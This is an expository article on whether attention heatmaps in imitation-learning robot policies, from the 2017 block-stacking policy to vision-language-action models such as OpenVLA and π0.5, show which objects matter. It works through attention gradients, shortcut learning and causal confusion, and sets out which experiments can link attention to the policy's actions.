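# Do attention weights in imitation-learning policies show which objects matter?

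## Imitation learning, soft attention and what the question asks

Imitation learning is a family of methods for programming a robot by example. A person steers the robot through a task many times, usually by remote control, and a computer fits a function, called the policy, to the recordings. The policy maps what the robot observes (camera images, the positions of its own joints, often a written instruction) to the next movement. In current systems the policy is a large neural network, and most of these networks contain soft attention, a component that gives every part of the input a numerical weight. Researchers like to draw the weights as a heatmap over the camera image, and the bright spots often fall on the object the robot is about to grasp. The weights may show that the network has learned which objects matter, but heatmaps alone are not enough to establish this.

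Most of the argument uses one example, in which a robot arm must put block A on top of block B. Blocks C and D are also on the table but aren't part of the task. The task has two stages, grasping A and then placing it on B.

A demonstration of this task is a recorded sequence $(o_1,a_1),\dots,(o_T,a_T)$, where $o_t$ is what the robot's sensors registered at moment $t$ and $a_t$ is what the human operator made the arm do. Behavioural cloning treats such recordings as an ordinary supervised-learning problem. The network $\pi_\theta$, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, receives an observation and predicts an action; a loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the prediction lies from the operator's action; training changes $\theta$ to shrink the average loss over the set of demonstrations $D$:

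$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(o,a)\sim D}\big[\mathcal{L}(\pi_\theta(o),\,a)\big]$$

This formula has no term for block A, and it doesn't record that the operator moved left because A was on the left. If the network learns to treat A differently from C, that is because doing so lowers the error in its predicted movements. In this action-only training, the loss depends on predicted actions, and there are no labels for where to attend.

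### Scores, softmax, weighted sum

Soft attention comes from machine translation. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, built a network that drew on different English words for each French word it produced. For every input item $j$, represented by a vector $h_j$, the network computes a score $e_j$. A softmax turns the scores into weights, and the output is the weighted sum of the items:

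$$\alpha_j = \frac{\exp(e_j)}{\sum_k \exp(e_k)}, \qquad c = \sum_j \alpha_j h_j$$

The weights are positive and sum to one. Because the whole calculation is smooth, training can pass the error in the final translation back through it to adjust the scores, so nobody has to label which English word goes with which French one. People have read the weights as importance since the method was introduced, when Bahdanau and colleagues plotted them and took the plots to show which source words were "more important" for each output word.

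Suppose the scores for the blocks on the table are 3 for A, 2 for B and 0 for C and D. The softmax gives A a weight of about 0.68, B 0.25, and C and D 0.03 each. If the vectors are simply the blocks' positions along the table's edge, at 10, 30, 50 and 70 centimetres, the weighted sum is roughly 18 centimetres. No block is there, so a single average is a poor way to represent two positions.

The transformer, the architecture behind almost every network discussed here, gets around this by running several attention operations side by side. In the version that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced, each item supplies two vectors, a key and a value, and whatever is gathering information supplies a query. The score is the dot product of query and key, divided by the square root of their length $d_k$ so that large scores do not push the softmax to extremes.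 Stacking the queries, keys and values as the rows of matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$ gives

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

An item's key determines how much weight it gets, and its value determines what it contributes. Separate learned matrices produce the key and the value, so an item can draw a large weight and still contribute very little (attention sinks are the extreme case). Attention operations that run in parallel are called heads, and each has its own matrices. Vaswani and colleagues used eight heads per layer and joined their outputs. With two heads, one can put its weight on A and the other on B, so the joined output preserves both positions. They also suggested that, as a side benefit, attention "could yield more interpretable models".

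A transformer policy has many attention maps, because it has many layers, several heads in each layer, and a separate set of weights for every query at every moment. Anyone who draws a heatmap has to select some of these weights or average over them, and the choice of query alone can change the result. *LiLa-WAM* (2026) describes a robot policy with two kinds of query. It reports that the queries that generate actions attended more to the arm and gripper, while the query that carries the task context attended more to the objects, such as a hammer and the block it had to hit.

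### Lists of objects and grids of patches

Policies also differ in what their attention weights apply to. In the simplest designs, the input is a list of objects. The block-stacking policy in *One-Shot Imitation Learning* (Duan, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2017) received each block's coordinates as a separate entry, so each weight corresponded to a specific block.

Most policies now start from camera images instead, where the items are patches. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) showed that a transformer can process an image by cutting it into small squares and treating each square like a word. An image of $H \times W$ pixels with patches $P$ pixels wide yields $N = HW/P^2$ items. For instance, an image 224 pixels square with 14-pixel patches becomes a 16 by 16 grid of 256 patches.

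A single image patch may contain a corner of block A, the tip of the gripper and a strip of table, while the rest of A spreads over three or four other patches. So the claim that the policy attended to A depends on someone outside the network deciding which patches belong to A.

### Vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a policy built on a pretrained vision-language model, a network that has learned from huge numbers of images and texts to describe pictures and answer questions about them. Developers then train it on robot demonstrations, so that it takes camera images and an instruction such as "put A on B" and outputs movements. *OpenEAI-Platform* (2026) describes the usual design as a vision-language backbone, mostly of two to four billion parameters, plus an action head that produces either continuous values or discrete tokens (units of a transformer's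 input or output, such as pieces of words). Developers hope the model can use what it learned from web data, such as what a mug looks like, when it controls a robot arm.

Two VLAs recur in this literature, largely because outsiders can obtain them and take them apart.

OpenVLA has seven billion parameters and learned from 970,000 robot demonstrations. It takes one camera image, which *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) counts as 256 patches, and outputs seven numbers that specify a small movement of the robot's hand. *OpenVLA* (2024) divides the range of each number into 256 bins, and each bin replaces a rarely used token in the vocabulary of Llama 2, the language model at OpenVLA's core. OpenVLA therefore generates a movement one token at a time, as a chatbot generates a sentence. The robot training scores only those action tokens, so it is a fairly clean case of action-only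 training, apart from whatever the backbone had learned beforehand.

π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, works differently. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, attached a smaller network, the action expert, to a vision-language backbone. It begins with random noise in place of the next 50 actions and in ten steps pushes the noise towards a plausible movement, a technique known as flow matching. The two networks interact only through attention, and only in one direction: the action expert reads from the backbone, never the reverse. Everything it receives about the camera images arrives through attention, which makes the weights an obvious place to look. But π0.5 is not a clean case of action-only training. Black and colleagues also trained it to predict bounding boxes around relevant objects, to name the current subtask and to locate objects in web images. When its attention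 lands on the right mug, those labels may deserve some of the credit.

The two models also differ in which tokens can attend to which. *VLA-Trace* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) points out that π0.5 lets image patches and instruction words attend to each other freely, whereas OpenVLA puts the patches before the words and lets tokens attend only backward. A patch in OpenVLA therefore cannot take in any information from the instruction, so the word and action tokens have to match the instruction to the image.

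Researchers test both on LIBERO, a collection of 130 simulated tasks for a robot arm from Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *LIBERO*. Each task comes with 50 human demonstrations, and the simulator declares success when a logical condition such as On(A, B) holds. The collection has several suites:

- Spatial has two identical bowls that differ only in where they stand.
- Object asks for a different item in each task.
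- Goal keeps the scene and changes what to do in it.
- Long, also known as LIBERO-10, has ten tasks with more steps.

In the runs of Shi and colleagues, unmodified π0.5 succeeded in 93.5% of episodes on LIBERO-10 and 99.5% on Object, while OpenVLA succeeded in 58% and 74%. A simulator can also output which pixels belong to which object, so nobody has to label images by hand to check a heatmap.

### Relevance, attention, influence

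The phrase "the policy knows which objects matter" runs together three properties that one can check separately.

An object is relevant to a stage of the task if completing that stage requires locating or handling it. A is relevant while the arm is grasping, A and B are both relevant while it is placing, and C and D are never relevant. Relevance depends on the task, so it would be the same whichever network drove the arm.

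Attention to an object is the weight the network assigns to the object's entry or patches for a given query, layer and head.

Influence is causal. If an observation $o'$ is identical to $o$ except that B lies ten centimetres further left, the influence of B's position is the size of the difference between $\pi_\theta(o)$ and $\pi_\theta(o')$. If the arm heads for the same spot either way, B's position has no influence, even if the heatmap shows high attention on B.

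Relevance, attention and influence can each occur alone. Suppose B sat in the same place in every demonstration. A network can then match the operator perfectly by learning to carry A to that place, so B can be relevant without receiving attention or having any influence. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found similar behavior in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*. In five LIBERO-Object tasks, they swapped the requested object with another one in the scene and recorded where the gripper first closed. Five of the six VLAs they tested closed the gripper almost exclusively at the spot where the requested object had been during training, which now held something else.

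Attention can also fall on things that do not matter. C might receive attention weight because it is bright red, and later layers might then discard its contribution. *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) shows a baseline policy whose attention often spread over irrelevant background. The maps do not show whether that background affected the policy's movements.

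It is harder to spot an object that influences the action without mattering to the task or receiving much attention. If the operator always happened to leave C just behind A, C's position would predict A's, and the network might use that. Moving C would then make the hand drift, although C has no part in the task. The action queries might give C's patches almost no weight, because earlier layers had already copied the information into neighbouring patches.

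In the most instructive real case, attention was on the relevant object but had too little influence to decide the outcome. Zhang and colleagues measured attention in π0.5 from the words that name an object to the patches of the image. After they moved the object, this attention followed it, at 6.4 times the image average across nine objects. Yet in the swapped scenes the gripper closed on the moved object in only 42 of 200 episodes, and mostly went back to the old place. The attention did have an effect, since blocking the route by which patches pick up the instruction eliminated even the few successes that the team could not attribute to memorised places, but a stronger effect of the instruction usually overrode it.

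Different tests compare different pairs of these properties. Laying a heatmap over labelled objects compares attention with relevance, but it cannot measure influence because it involves no intervention. Moving, hiding or swapping an object and recording the change in the action compares relevance with influence, and needs no attention map. Connecting attention with influence requires intervening inside the network, for instance by blocking chosen items from attending to others. Shi and colleagues ran all three kinds of test on the same two models. They caution that blocking shows a connection is necessary under that particular intervention, not that it is sufficient.

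Published papers sometimes claim more than attention heatmaps can support. *WorldGuide* (2026) presents heatmaps concentrated on grippers, handles and bowls, and concludes that they provide "high interpretability" and explain why the policy generalises. Such heatmaps support only an informal match between attention and relevance. Explaining generalisation requires evidence about what influences the policy's actions. *What Limits Cross-Task Generalization in World Action Models?* (2026) uses very similar heatmaps more appropriately, offering them only as qualitative illustration and basing its analysis on how sensitive the predicted action is to changes in the image.

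### What hangs on the answer

Engineers want to know why a robot failed because different causes need different repairs. If the gripper closes beside block A, the network may have mislocated A, or it may have located A correctly and then moved according to something else. π0.5 and its predecessor π0 both tend to return to an object's old position after it has moved. Zhang and colleagues found that π0.5 still carried usable information about the new position, but that in π0 the attention from the object's name no longer followed the object, which leaves much less information for a repair to use.

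Safety near people is a second reason. Black and colleagues ran π0.5 in real homes, where it sent target positions to simple motor controllers 50 times a second, with no separate trajectory planning or collision detection. In such a set-up, if somebody's hand lies next to the plate, the network's own response to those pixels has to keep the gripper away. A heatmap that highlights the hand would falsely reassure an onlooker if the attention weight there had no effect on the motion.

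People also want to predict what a policy will do in new settings, and ordinary test scores predict this poorly. π0.5 scored 99.5% on the Object suite, but Zhang and colleagues measured 16.6% once the requested objects had changed places. In the familiar scenes, the object is exactly where it was in the demonstrations, so a policy that locates it in the image and a policy that has memorised its position send the arm to the same point. A heatmap from such a scene can show a bright patch on the object in either case.

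## What training on actions alone can teach attention

In action-only training, the error in the predicted action is the only training signal for the attention weights. Backpropagation calculates how much each number inside the network, including each attention weight, contributed to that error. For a single attention head, we can write the result as an exact formula, which shows when learning to copy an operator's movements will increase attention to block A and when it won't.

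### The gradient of an attention score

Let the items have contents $m_1,\dots,m_n$ and scores $s_1,\dots,s_n$. In this section, $a_i$ is the softmax weight on item $i$, not an action, and $o=\sum_i a_i m_i$ is the output of attention, not an observation. Later layers turn $o$ into an action, which determines the loss $L$. Write $g=\partial L/\partial o$. The loss increases fastest when $o$ moves in the direction of $g$, so $-g$ is the direction of improvement.

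The weight on item $j$ enters the output multiplied by $m_j$, which gives $\partial L/\partial a_j = g\cdot m_j$. The weights must sum to one, so raising one score changes all of them: $\partial a_j/\partial s_i = a_j(\delta_{ij}-a_i)$, where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i=j$ and 0 otherwise. The chain rule combines the two:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_i}=\sum_j (g\cdot m_j)\,a_j(\delta_{ij}-a_i)=a_i\,g\cdot m_i-a_i\,g\cdot\sum_j a_j m_j=a_i\,g\cdot(m_i-o)$$

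*Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) derives this for the loss used to train language models. *Scaled-Dot-Product Attention as One-Sided Entropic Optimal Transport* (2025) proves it for any differentiable loss, including the usual losses for robot policies.

Gradient descent changes each score by a small step against its gradient. If the output is too far to the right, items whose content lies to the left of the current output gain score, and items to the right of it lose score. In general, weight moves towards items that would improve the action more than the current mixture does. An item only has to be better than that mixture to gain weight, so it can gain weight without being the correct object.

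The factor $a_i$ makes learning slow for items with small weights. If block A has a weight of 0.001 and block C has 0.4, A's score changes 400 times more slowly than C's for the same difference in content. *Self-Adjust Softmax* (2025) points out that when one weight is close to 1, the gradients on all the scores vanish. The output then nearly equals the favoured item's content, so $m_i-o$ is close to zero for that item, and $a_i$ is close to zero for the others. A head that puts nearly all its weight on the wrong block can keep doing so even while the error in the action remains large.

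*Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (2026) reports that training also tends to push weights towards these extremes. Agarwal and colleagues describe a feedback loop that contributes to this. A transformer also learns the content of each item, and an item that already has a large weight gets larger updates to its content. These updates make the item more useful to the queries that read it, which raises its weight further.

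Learning which item to attend to can take a long time. *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) studied a task with one relevant item in a sequence of 512. Learning began with a plateau, and the weights that convert an item's content into an answer started to improve before attention did. This order is consistent with the formula, because $g$ contains little information about which item would help until later layers can make some use of the content.

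### Three blocks on a line

Put three blocks on a line and let the correct action be to reach for the middle one, at position 1. The policy simply moves to $o$, each block's content is its position, and the loss is $\tfrac12(o-1)^2$, so $g=o-1$. The weights start at 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, with the target getting the least. The gradients on the three scores depend on where the other blocks stand:

| Positions | Output $o$ | $g$ | Left block | Target | Right block |
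|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 2) | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1, 3) | 1.4 | +0.4 | −0.224 | −0.032 | +0.256 |
| (−1, 1, 2) | 0.6 | −0.4 | +0.256 | −0.032 | −0.224 |
| Sum | | | +0.032 | −0.064 | +0.032 |

With the blocks at 0, 1 and 2, the output is already right and the scores do not change, even though 80% of the attention is on the wrong blocks.

With the left block at 0, the target at 1 and the right block at 3, the hand overshoots. Gradient descent correctly lowers the right block's score, but it raises the left block's score seven times as fast as the target's, because the left block lies further in the direction the output has to move. Training on this layout alone could end with two thirds of the weight on the left block, one third on the right and practically none on the target, since the weighted average of the positions would also be 1.

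The mirror-image layout has the opposite bias. When training includes both layouts, the effects on the outer blocks largely cancel, and gradient descent raises the target's score and lowers the other two. Only the weights (0, 1, 0) give the right output in both layouts. Training on actions therefore shifts attention toward the target only when the layouts vary.

Adding up gradients across layouts assumes that a block keeps its score when it moves, so the network must recognise the block by something like its colour. Theorists study the same situation as single-location regression, where the answer depends on one item whose position in the list changes between examples. *Attention layers provably solve single-location regression* (2024) proves that gradient descent finds that item in a simplified attention model. The proof relies on a learnable feature that marks the relevant item, and *Statistical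 Advantage of Softmax Attention* (2025) states that without such structure there is "little hope" of retrieving it.

The toy policy also can't output 1 without using the blocks. Most real networks have other inputs and constant terms. Since the target is at 1 in every layout above, a network with a constant term could output 1 each time without using the blocks.

Duan and colleagues' block-stacking policy is much closer to the favourable case. The blocks' starting positions vary between episodes, and the network receives block positions relative to the gripper. The module that computes the movement gets only the robot's state and the block positions that attention extracts, so accurate movement depends on attention supplying the right coordinates.

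### Easier ways to predict the action

All inputs to a policy share one error signal. If another input already predicts the action well, $g$ shrinks, and the gradient on every attention score shrinks with it.

A target that never moves creates this situation. *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned π0 to put a pen into a holder, using demonstrations in which the table was always 80 cm high and the holder always stood in the same place. The policy also received proprioception, the robot's readings of its own position. It succeeded in all 30 trials at 80 cm and in none of 30 at either 72 or 90 cm. When the researchers shifted the height reading to match the new table, the policy succeeded in all 30 trials at each height, so the reading had caused the failures. A policy without proprioception but with two wide-angle wrist cameras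 succeeded in all 30 trials at 72 cm and 29 of 30 at 90 cm.

The task was harder when the team moved the holder by 5 or 10 cm. The policy with proprioception always failed, while the one without it succeeded 58% of the time. That rate rose to 100% when the team also removed the overhead camera, whose images change when objects move.

More varied data helped less than the three-block example might suggest. Zhao and colleagues also collected demonstrations at table heights from 75 to 84 cm and kept proprioception as an input, but success reached only 11.7% at the two test heights, both outside that range. These experiments measured success, not attention. In *Attention from Action, for Action*, however, Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an attention module on robot actions alone, and they likewise warn that it has little incentive to localise visual evidence when proprioception or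 a regular trajectory predicts the action.

A policy can learn to neglect vision even when the target's position varies. In *When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested policies in simulation with objects in random starting positions. Adding proprioception to a vision-only policy lowered its success from 91.8% to 78.4% on a pick-and-place task and from 63.2% to 48.8% on picking from a bin. They argue that the network reduces its loss fastest by relying on proprioception, so the visual part learns little. While a gripper is closing, for example, the image changes by only a few pixels, but a single number in the proprioceptive input tracks the closing directly.

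To find out when this matters, the team let the vision-only policy carry out an assembly task and handed control to the combined policy for ten time steps. The swap made little difference during a steady movement but noticeably hurt performance when the robot had to locate the next target, which is when one would want attention on an object.

Their remedy estimates the probability $\rho$ that the robot is between two movements, and scales updates to the proprioceptive part of the network in proportion to $1-\rho$. The training loss fell more slowly at first but ended lower, and the success rate rose to 94.2% on pick-and-place and 70.4% on bin-picking. Both figures beat the vision-only policy, so proprioception was useful once it no longer crowded out vision. *Policy-Induced Hand Priors in Humanoid Dual-Arm Manipulation* (2026) raises the related question of whether a two-armed robot's starting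 pose alone can serve as a shortcut for choosing how to act.

Two cameras that show the same thing cause a different problem. If two patches have identical content, only the sum of their weights affects the output, so the loss does not depend on how the network divides attention between them. The gradients of their scores differ only in the factor $a_i$, so when both scores are rising, the patch that happened to start with more weight gains faster. An overhead camera's heatmap can then fail to highlight block A because the policy is getting A's position from the wrist camera. Zhuang and colleagues noticed that when they trained with both views, attention in the fixed camera's image occasionally moved on to the next target.

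Some cues merely accompany the expert's action. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, fine-tuned π0 on two sets of demonstrations, each with its own camera viewpoint and instruction. When they paired the first viewpoint with the second instruction, the robot carried out the first instruction. The viewpoint had predicted the right action throughout training, so the loss never required the policy to use the instruction.

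They also quantify how strongly such data tie a relevant factor $u$, such as the object's position, to an irrelevant one $v$, such as the viewpoint. For two equally large datasets that have no values of $u$ or $v$ in common, the normalised mutual information (0 if the factors are independent, 1 if each determines the other) is

$$\bar I(u,v)=\frac{4}{C+4}$$

where $C$ adds up the entropies, in bits, of both factors within both datasets. With one viewpoint and one position per dataset, $C=0$ and the value is 1. With four equally likely viewpoints and four equally likely positions in each, $C=8$ and the value falls to a third.

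The formula assumes that the two factors vary independently within each dataset, and this matters in practice. When Xing and colleagues went from two viewpoints to ten but gave every task its own viewpoint, a small VLA's success on new combinations dropped to zero. On the real robot, adding demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both viewpoints, reduced a human-scored measure of shortcut use from 0.6 to 0 and raised success on new combinations from 20% to 75%.

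### Causal confusion

Some inputs predict the expert's action because the action produced them. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example. Two identical networks learn to drive from recordings of a human driver. Network A receives images of the road and the dashboard, and network B receives the same images with the dashboard masked out. Both reach a low training error, but only B drives well on the road. The dashboard has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes, and A has learned to brake when the light is on. When A is driving, the light stays off until A itself brakes, so nothing triggers A to brake for a pedestrian.

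The gradient formula applies here unchanged. In the recordings, the light's content agrees with the driver's action in almost every braking frame. A pedestrian is a weaker predictor, because pedestrians vary in appearance and drivers also brake for red traffic lights. An attention head that can read both will therefore tend to gain more from attending to the light. Action-only training rewards attention to inputs that predict the expert's action, even if those inputs did not cause it.

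De Haan and colleagues describe this with a causal model. The previous state and the previous action both shape the current observation $X$. Some parts of $X$ influence the expert's next action $A$, and the rest, the nuisance variables, are correlated with it only through that shared past. Behavioural cloning estimates $p(A\mid X)$, the distribution of the expert's action given the observation. A policy that must handle new situations needs $p(A\mid do(X))$, the distribution of the expert's action if someone set $X$ by hand. For example, if a mechanic switched on the brake light, the human driver would not brake. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (2026) makes the same distinction between predicting an expert's action and asking how it would change under an intervention on the state.

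Ordinary validation doesn't catch the problem, because in held-out recordings the expert is still driving and the light still matches the pedal. To demonstrate this, de Haan and colleagues trained identical networks on two versions of the same demonstrations, which came from a simulated car on a hill (MountainCar), a one-legged robot (Hopper) and three Atari games. The "original" version omitted the expert's previous action, and the "confounded" version included it, in the games as a small symbol drawn on the screen.

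All the policies reached near-zero error on held-out expert data. When they had to act, the original policies approached the expert's score with more demonstrations, while the confounded ones needed many more demonstrations or failed completely. In Pong, the confounded policy scored lower than the original policy, despite its lower validation loss.

The misleading cue in those experiments was deliberate. The paper also cites a more natural case from earlier work by Wang and colleagues, who trained networks to drive in the video game GTA V with and without a record of the car's recent positions. The network with the record predicted held-out data better, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 0.834, against 0.989 for the network without it. But when driving, it covered about half the distance and averaged 6.49 collisions, against 3.38 for the other network. A car's recent positions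 are useful information, but they also reveal the driver's recent actions, which drivers usually continue.

These comparisons establish which inputs the policies relied on, but none of them measured attention weights. We can only infer that a soft attention map would have given high weight to the same cues, though the gradient makes this plausible.

### Remedies for causal confusion

Passive recordings cannot in general separate causes from correlates, so de Haan and colleagues propose adding interventions. They assume that the observation consists of $n$ separate factors, each of which either is or isn't a cause of the expert's action. That gives $2^n$ hypotheses, each written as a string $G$ of zeros and ones. A single network learns a policy for all of them. At each training step, they draw a random $G$, blank out the factors marked zero, and train the network to predict the action from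 the rest.

It then chooses among the hypotheses in one of two ways. In the first, the robot acts under different choices of $G$, and a linear model estimates from each episode's total reward which factors are worth keeping. In the second, an expert says what they would have done in the situations where the candidate policies disagree most.

On MountainCar and Hopper, the reward version recovered the true causes and nearly matched the original policy's performance within tens of episodes. The expert-query version needed far fewer queries than DAgger, in which an expert labels the states that the learner's own policy visits. DAgger took hundreds of queries on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to reach similar rewards.

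Images are harder because pixels aren't separate factors. For the Atari games, the team first compressed each frame into 30 or 50 numbers with a network trained to make each number capture a different aspect of the scene. The reward version matched the unconfounded policy that used the same compression on two of the three games, but the query version did not work. On MountainCar, mixing the factors with a random rotation lowered the score from −137 to −145 with rewards and from −140 to −165 with expert queries. De Haan and colleagues acknowledge that they validated the method only in fairly simple synthetic settings.

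A transformer policy makes the search far larger. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) adds a search over causal graphs to such a policy and reports better generalisation than the unmodified version. The policy's image encoder outputs 153,600 numbers, and the paper acknowledges that searching all $2^{153{,}600}$ possible graphs is infeasible.

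Other papers propose less demanding methods. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) concentrates on one nuisance variable, the previous action, and calls the resulting failure the copycat problem. Because this variable is known in advance, the method can work from recordings alone. For self-driving cars, *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) describes the even simpler method of hiding the car's past positions in half of the training examples.

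*Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2021) groups pixels into object-like regions and hides whole regions at random during training, so that the policy can't rely on any single one. Nobody has to specify which object is misleading the policy. *GABRIL* (2025) uses recordings of human gaze as an additional training signal and finds that this method and object-aware regularization work better together.

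In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) intervene by choosing how each episode starts, which is often possible. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their procedure never hides an observation that influences the expert. They tested it on two small control problems with factors that were already separate. For the block-stacking robot, this would mean placing C independently of A before each demonstration, which the three-block example also requires.

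The problem still occurs in recent work. *Aero-VPA* (2026) reports a cloned drone policy that completed none of its 60 missions, although its first predicted velocity had a median error of 0.02 m/s on 5,000 held-out expert frames. The researchers replaced one input at a time with the same input from another frame and found that the policy was copying its last command. In the expert data, that command was within about 0.02 m/s of the next one. When they withheld the last command, the policy copied the measured velocity instead and still failed. DAgger did not remove the shortcut on expert frames either.

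## Reading heatmaps: the block-stacking policy of 2017 and its successors

Failures like these are hard to spot in ordinary test scores, so researchers often look at a policy's attention weights. The block-stacking policy of Duan and colleagues is well suited to this because each weight belongs to one block and the blocks' positions vary.

Ordinary behavioural cloning produces a policy for one task, but Duan and colleagues wanted a single network that could copy any arrangement of blocks after one demonstration. They write each arrangement as a string of letters. In "ab cde", A sits on B, and a second tower has C on D on E. Stacking one block on another is one stage, so this arrangement takes three. The team used 140 arrangements for training and 43 for testing, each with 2 to 10 blocks. A hand-written program controlled a simulated arm to produce 1,000 demonstrations per training arrangement,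 with some noise added to the actions so that the demonstrations covered more situations.

Each training example combined two demonstrations of the same arrangement. The policy received the first one, plus the block positions at a single moment of the second, and had to predict the action at that moment. It has three parts:

- The demonstration network randomly drops 95% of the recording's time steps and computes a vector for every block at each remaining step. Attention between blocks lets each vector include information about the other blocks.
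- The context network compares those vectors with the current block positions. It uses attention over the demonstration's time steps and attention over the blocks.
- The manipulation network, a plain network with two hidden layers, chooses the arm's next movement.

The context network ends with an attention step whose two queries are learned in training and then stay the same in every situation. Duan and colleagues meant one for the source block, which the arm has to pick up, and one for the target block, on which it has to place the source. Each query has two heads, which makes four heads in all. If $p_j$ is the position of block $j$ relative to the gripper and $\alpha_{kj}$ is the weight that head $k$ gives it, then

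$$r_k=\sum_j \alpha_{kj}\,p_j,\qquad \text{action}=f(g,\,r_1,\,r_2,\,r_3,\,r_4)$$

where $g$ consists of two numbers that describe whether the gripper is open. Each $r_k$ has three coordinates, so the manipulation network $f$ receives 14 numbers and nothing else.

### Six bands and one block

Duan and colleagues drew two heatmaps for one execution of the task "ab cde fg hij", which has ten blocks and six stages. The first plots the time steps of the demonstration against those of the execution. It has roughly six regions of high attention, and the team concluded that the policy had "essentially learned to segment the demonstrations" and to attend to key frames. The second plots the blocks against time, and the attention weight is concentrated on a small subset of them at almost every moment.

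In the appendix's maps of all the heads for this execution, the policy mostly attended to one block at a time, even though Duan and colleagues reason in the main text that the robot needs the positions of both the source and the target. They explain that during a grasp or a placement, the policy only needs the block that the gripper should aim for.

This is plausible, and the coordinates suggest another reason, which isn't in the paper. Positions are relative to the gripper, so A's coordinates hardly change once the gripper holds A. They would give the manipulation network little information, whereas B's coordinates show which way to move.

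But the one-block explanation came after the result, so the heatmap that suggested it can't also be used to test it. If the heads had split between source and target, the original reasoning would have explained that just as well. A test would need new predictions, for instance that attention switches from A to B at about the moment the gripper closes, in other executions and arrangements as well. Moving B slightly while the arm is reaching for A should also barely change the movement. Duan and colleagues report neither test.

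The six bands are also less precise than they look. Only about one in 20 of the recorded time steps remains, and four layers of convolutions combine each remaining step with others near it before the policy attends to the demonstration. The layer sizes in the appendix imply that one vector can draw on up to 16 remaining steps, which cover around 300 steps of the original recording. Recordings last from hundreds to thousands of steps. A bright band therefore marks a stretch of the demonstration, and the useful information may come from anywhere in it.

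### How tightly the weights constrain the action

The block heatmap is easier to interpret because the last attention step averages raw positions. If all four heads give block C zero weight, C's position contributes nothing to the 14 numbers, so moving C cannot change the action as long as the weights stay the same.

Modern transformers offer no such guarantee. In *Transformers for One-Shot Visual Imitation*, Dasari and Gupta (2020) built a successor that takes a video of one robot as input and controls another. Its attention layers have a residual connection, which adds a layer's input $x$ to the result of attention. Image features can therefore bypass attention and affect the action even if their attention weights are zero. The policy succeeded 88.8% of the time on 16 pick-and-place tasks, compared with 23.8% for a recurrent network with a simpler kind of attention. It also outperformed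 a version without attention layers, which shows that attention was useful to the policy. But a heatmap from such a network puts much weaker limits on what could have influenced the action than one from the 2017 policy.

Even in the block policy, a block with no weight can matter, because the positions of all the blocks help to determine the weights. If block $j$ moves by a small amount $\delta p_j$, the average changes by approximately

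$$\delta r_k \approx \alpha_{kj}\,\delta p_j+\sum_i p_i\,\delta\alpha_{ki}$$

The first term is the block's direct contribution, and the second comes from changes in the weights. Suppose A lies 10 cm to the right of the gripper with a weight of 0.99, and C lies 50 cm to the right with a weight of 0.01. The weighted average position is 10.4 cm. If C moves to 55 cm and the weights stay the same, the average rises by only 0.05 cm. If the move also raises C's weight to 0.05 and lowers A's to 0.95, the average rises by 1.85 cm, and nearly all of that increase comes from the new weights.

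Stacking makes this kind of influence unavoidable. The policy has no record of what it has done, so it must infer the current stage from the blocks' positions. While the arm is reaching for A, the heatmap may show all the weight on A. But if someone slid B underneath A, that stage would be complete, and a competent policy would move on to another block. B's position would then have changed the action even though B had no weight when it moved.

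### What the success rates add

Duan and colleagues also ran a simpler experiment in which a point moves across a plane to one of several landmarks, and a demonstration shows which one. They tested three networks with ten landmarks, on demonstrations and layouts that were not in the training data. A recurrent network without attention succeeded 50.5% of the time, a recurrent network with attention over the landmarks succeeded 85.9% of the time, and a network that used attention but read only the demonstration's final state succeeded every time. On demonstrations and layouts from the training data, the figures were 91.9%, 100% and 100%, so attention mainly helped the networks to generalise.

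These figures compare designs and don't measure the weights, but here we can infer roughly what the weights were from the design. The recurrent network with attention computes the weights from the demonstration alone, then uses them to average the landmark positions in the new scene. Its later steps depend only on that average and the point's own position. As in the three-block example, only one solution works reliably across varied layouts, so a network of this kind that nearly always succeeds must put nearly all its weight on the right landmark. We couldn't infer this for a network that could get the landmark positions another way.

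The team tested whether the block-stacking policy depended on the names of the blocks. Training had included the four-block tower "abcd" but none of the other 23 orders of the same blocks. The policy's success rate ranged from 82% to 95% across all 24 orders, with 83% on "abcd". A policy that had learned to pick up block C first would have failed on most of them, so this policy's choice of blocks must depend on the demonstration. But this result was likely from the start, because the network processes every block with the same parameters. The test also doesn't show which block gets the attention weight at a given moment.

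The breakdown of failures gives better evidence that the policy selects the right blocks. On arrangements with eight stages, the policy trained by behavioural cloning succeeded in about a quarter of its runs and the hand-written program in about 30%. But only 1.1% of the policy's runs failed because it built something incompatible with the demonstration. Most of the failures were accidents, such as a block falling off the table. Because the manipulation network receives only averages, the weights must usually have identified suitable blocks. However, an accident can end a run before the policy makes a wrong choice, so 1.1% may understate how often it would make one.

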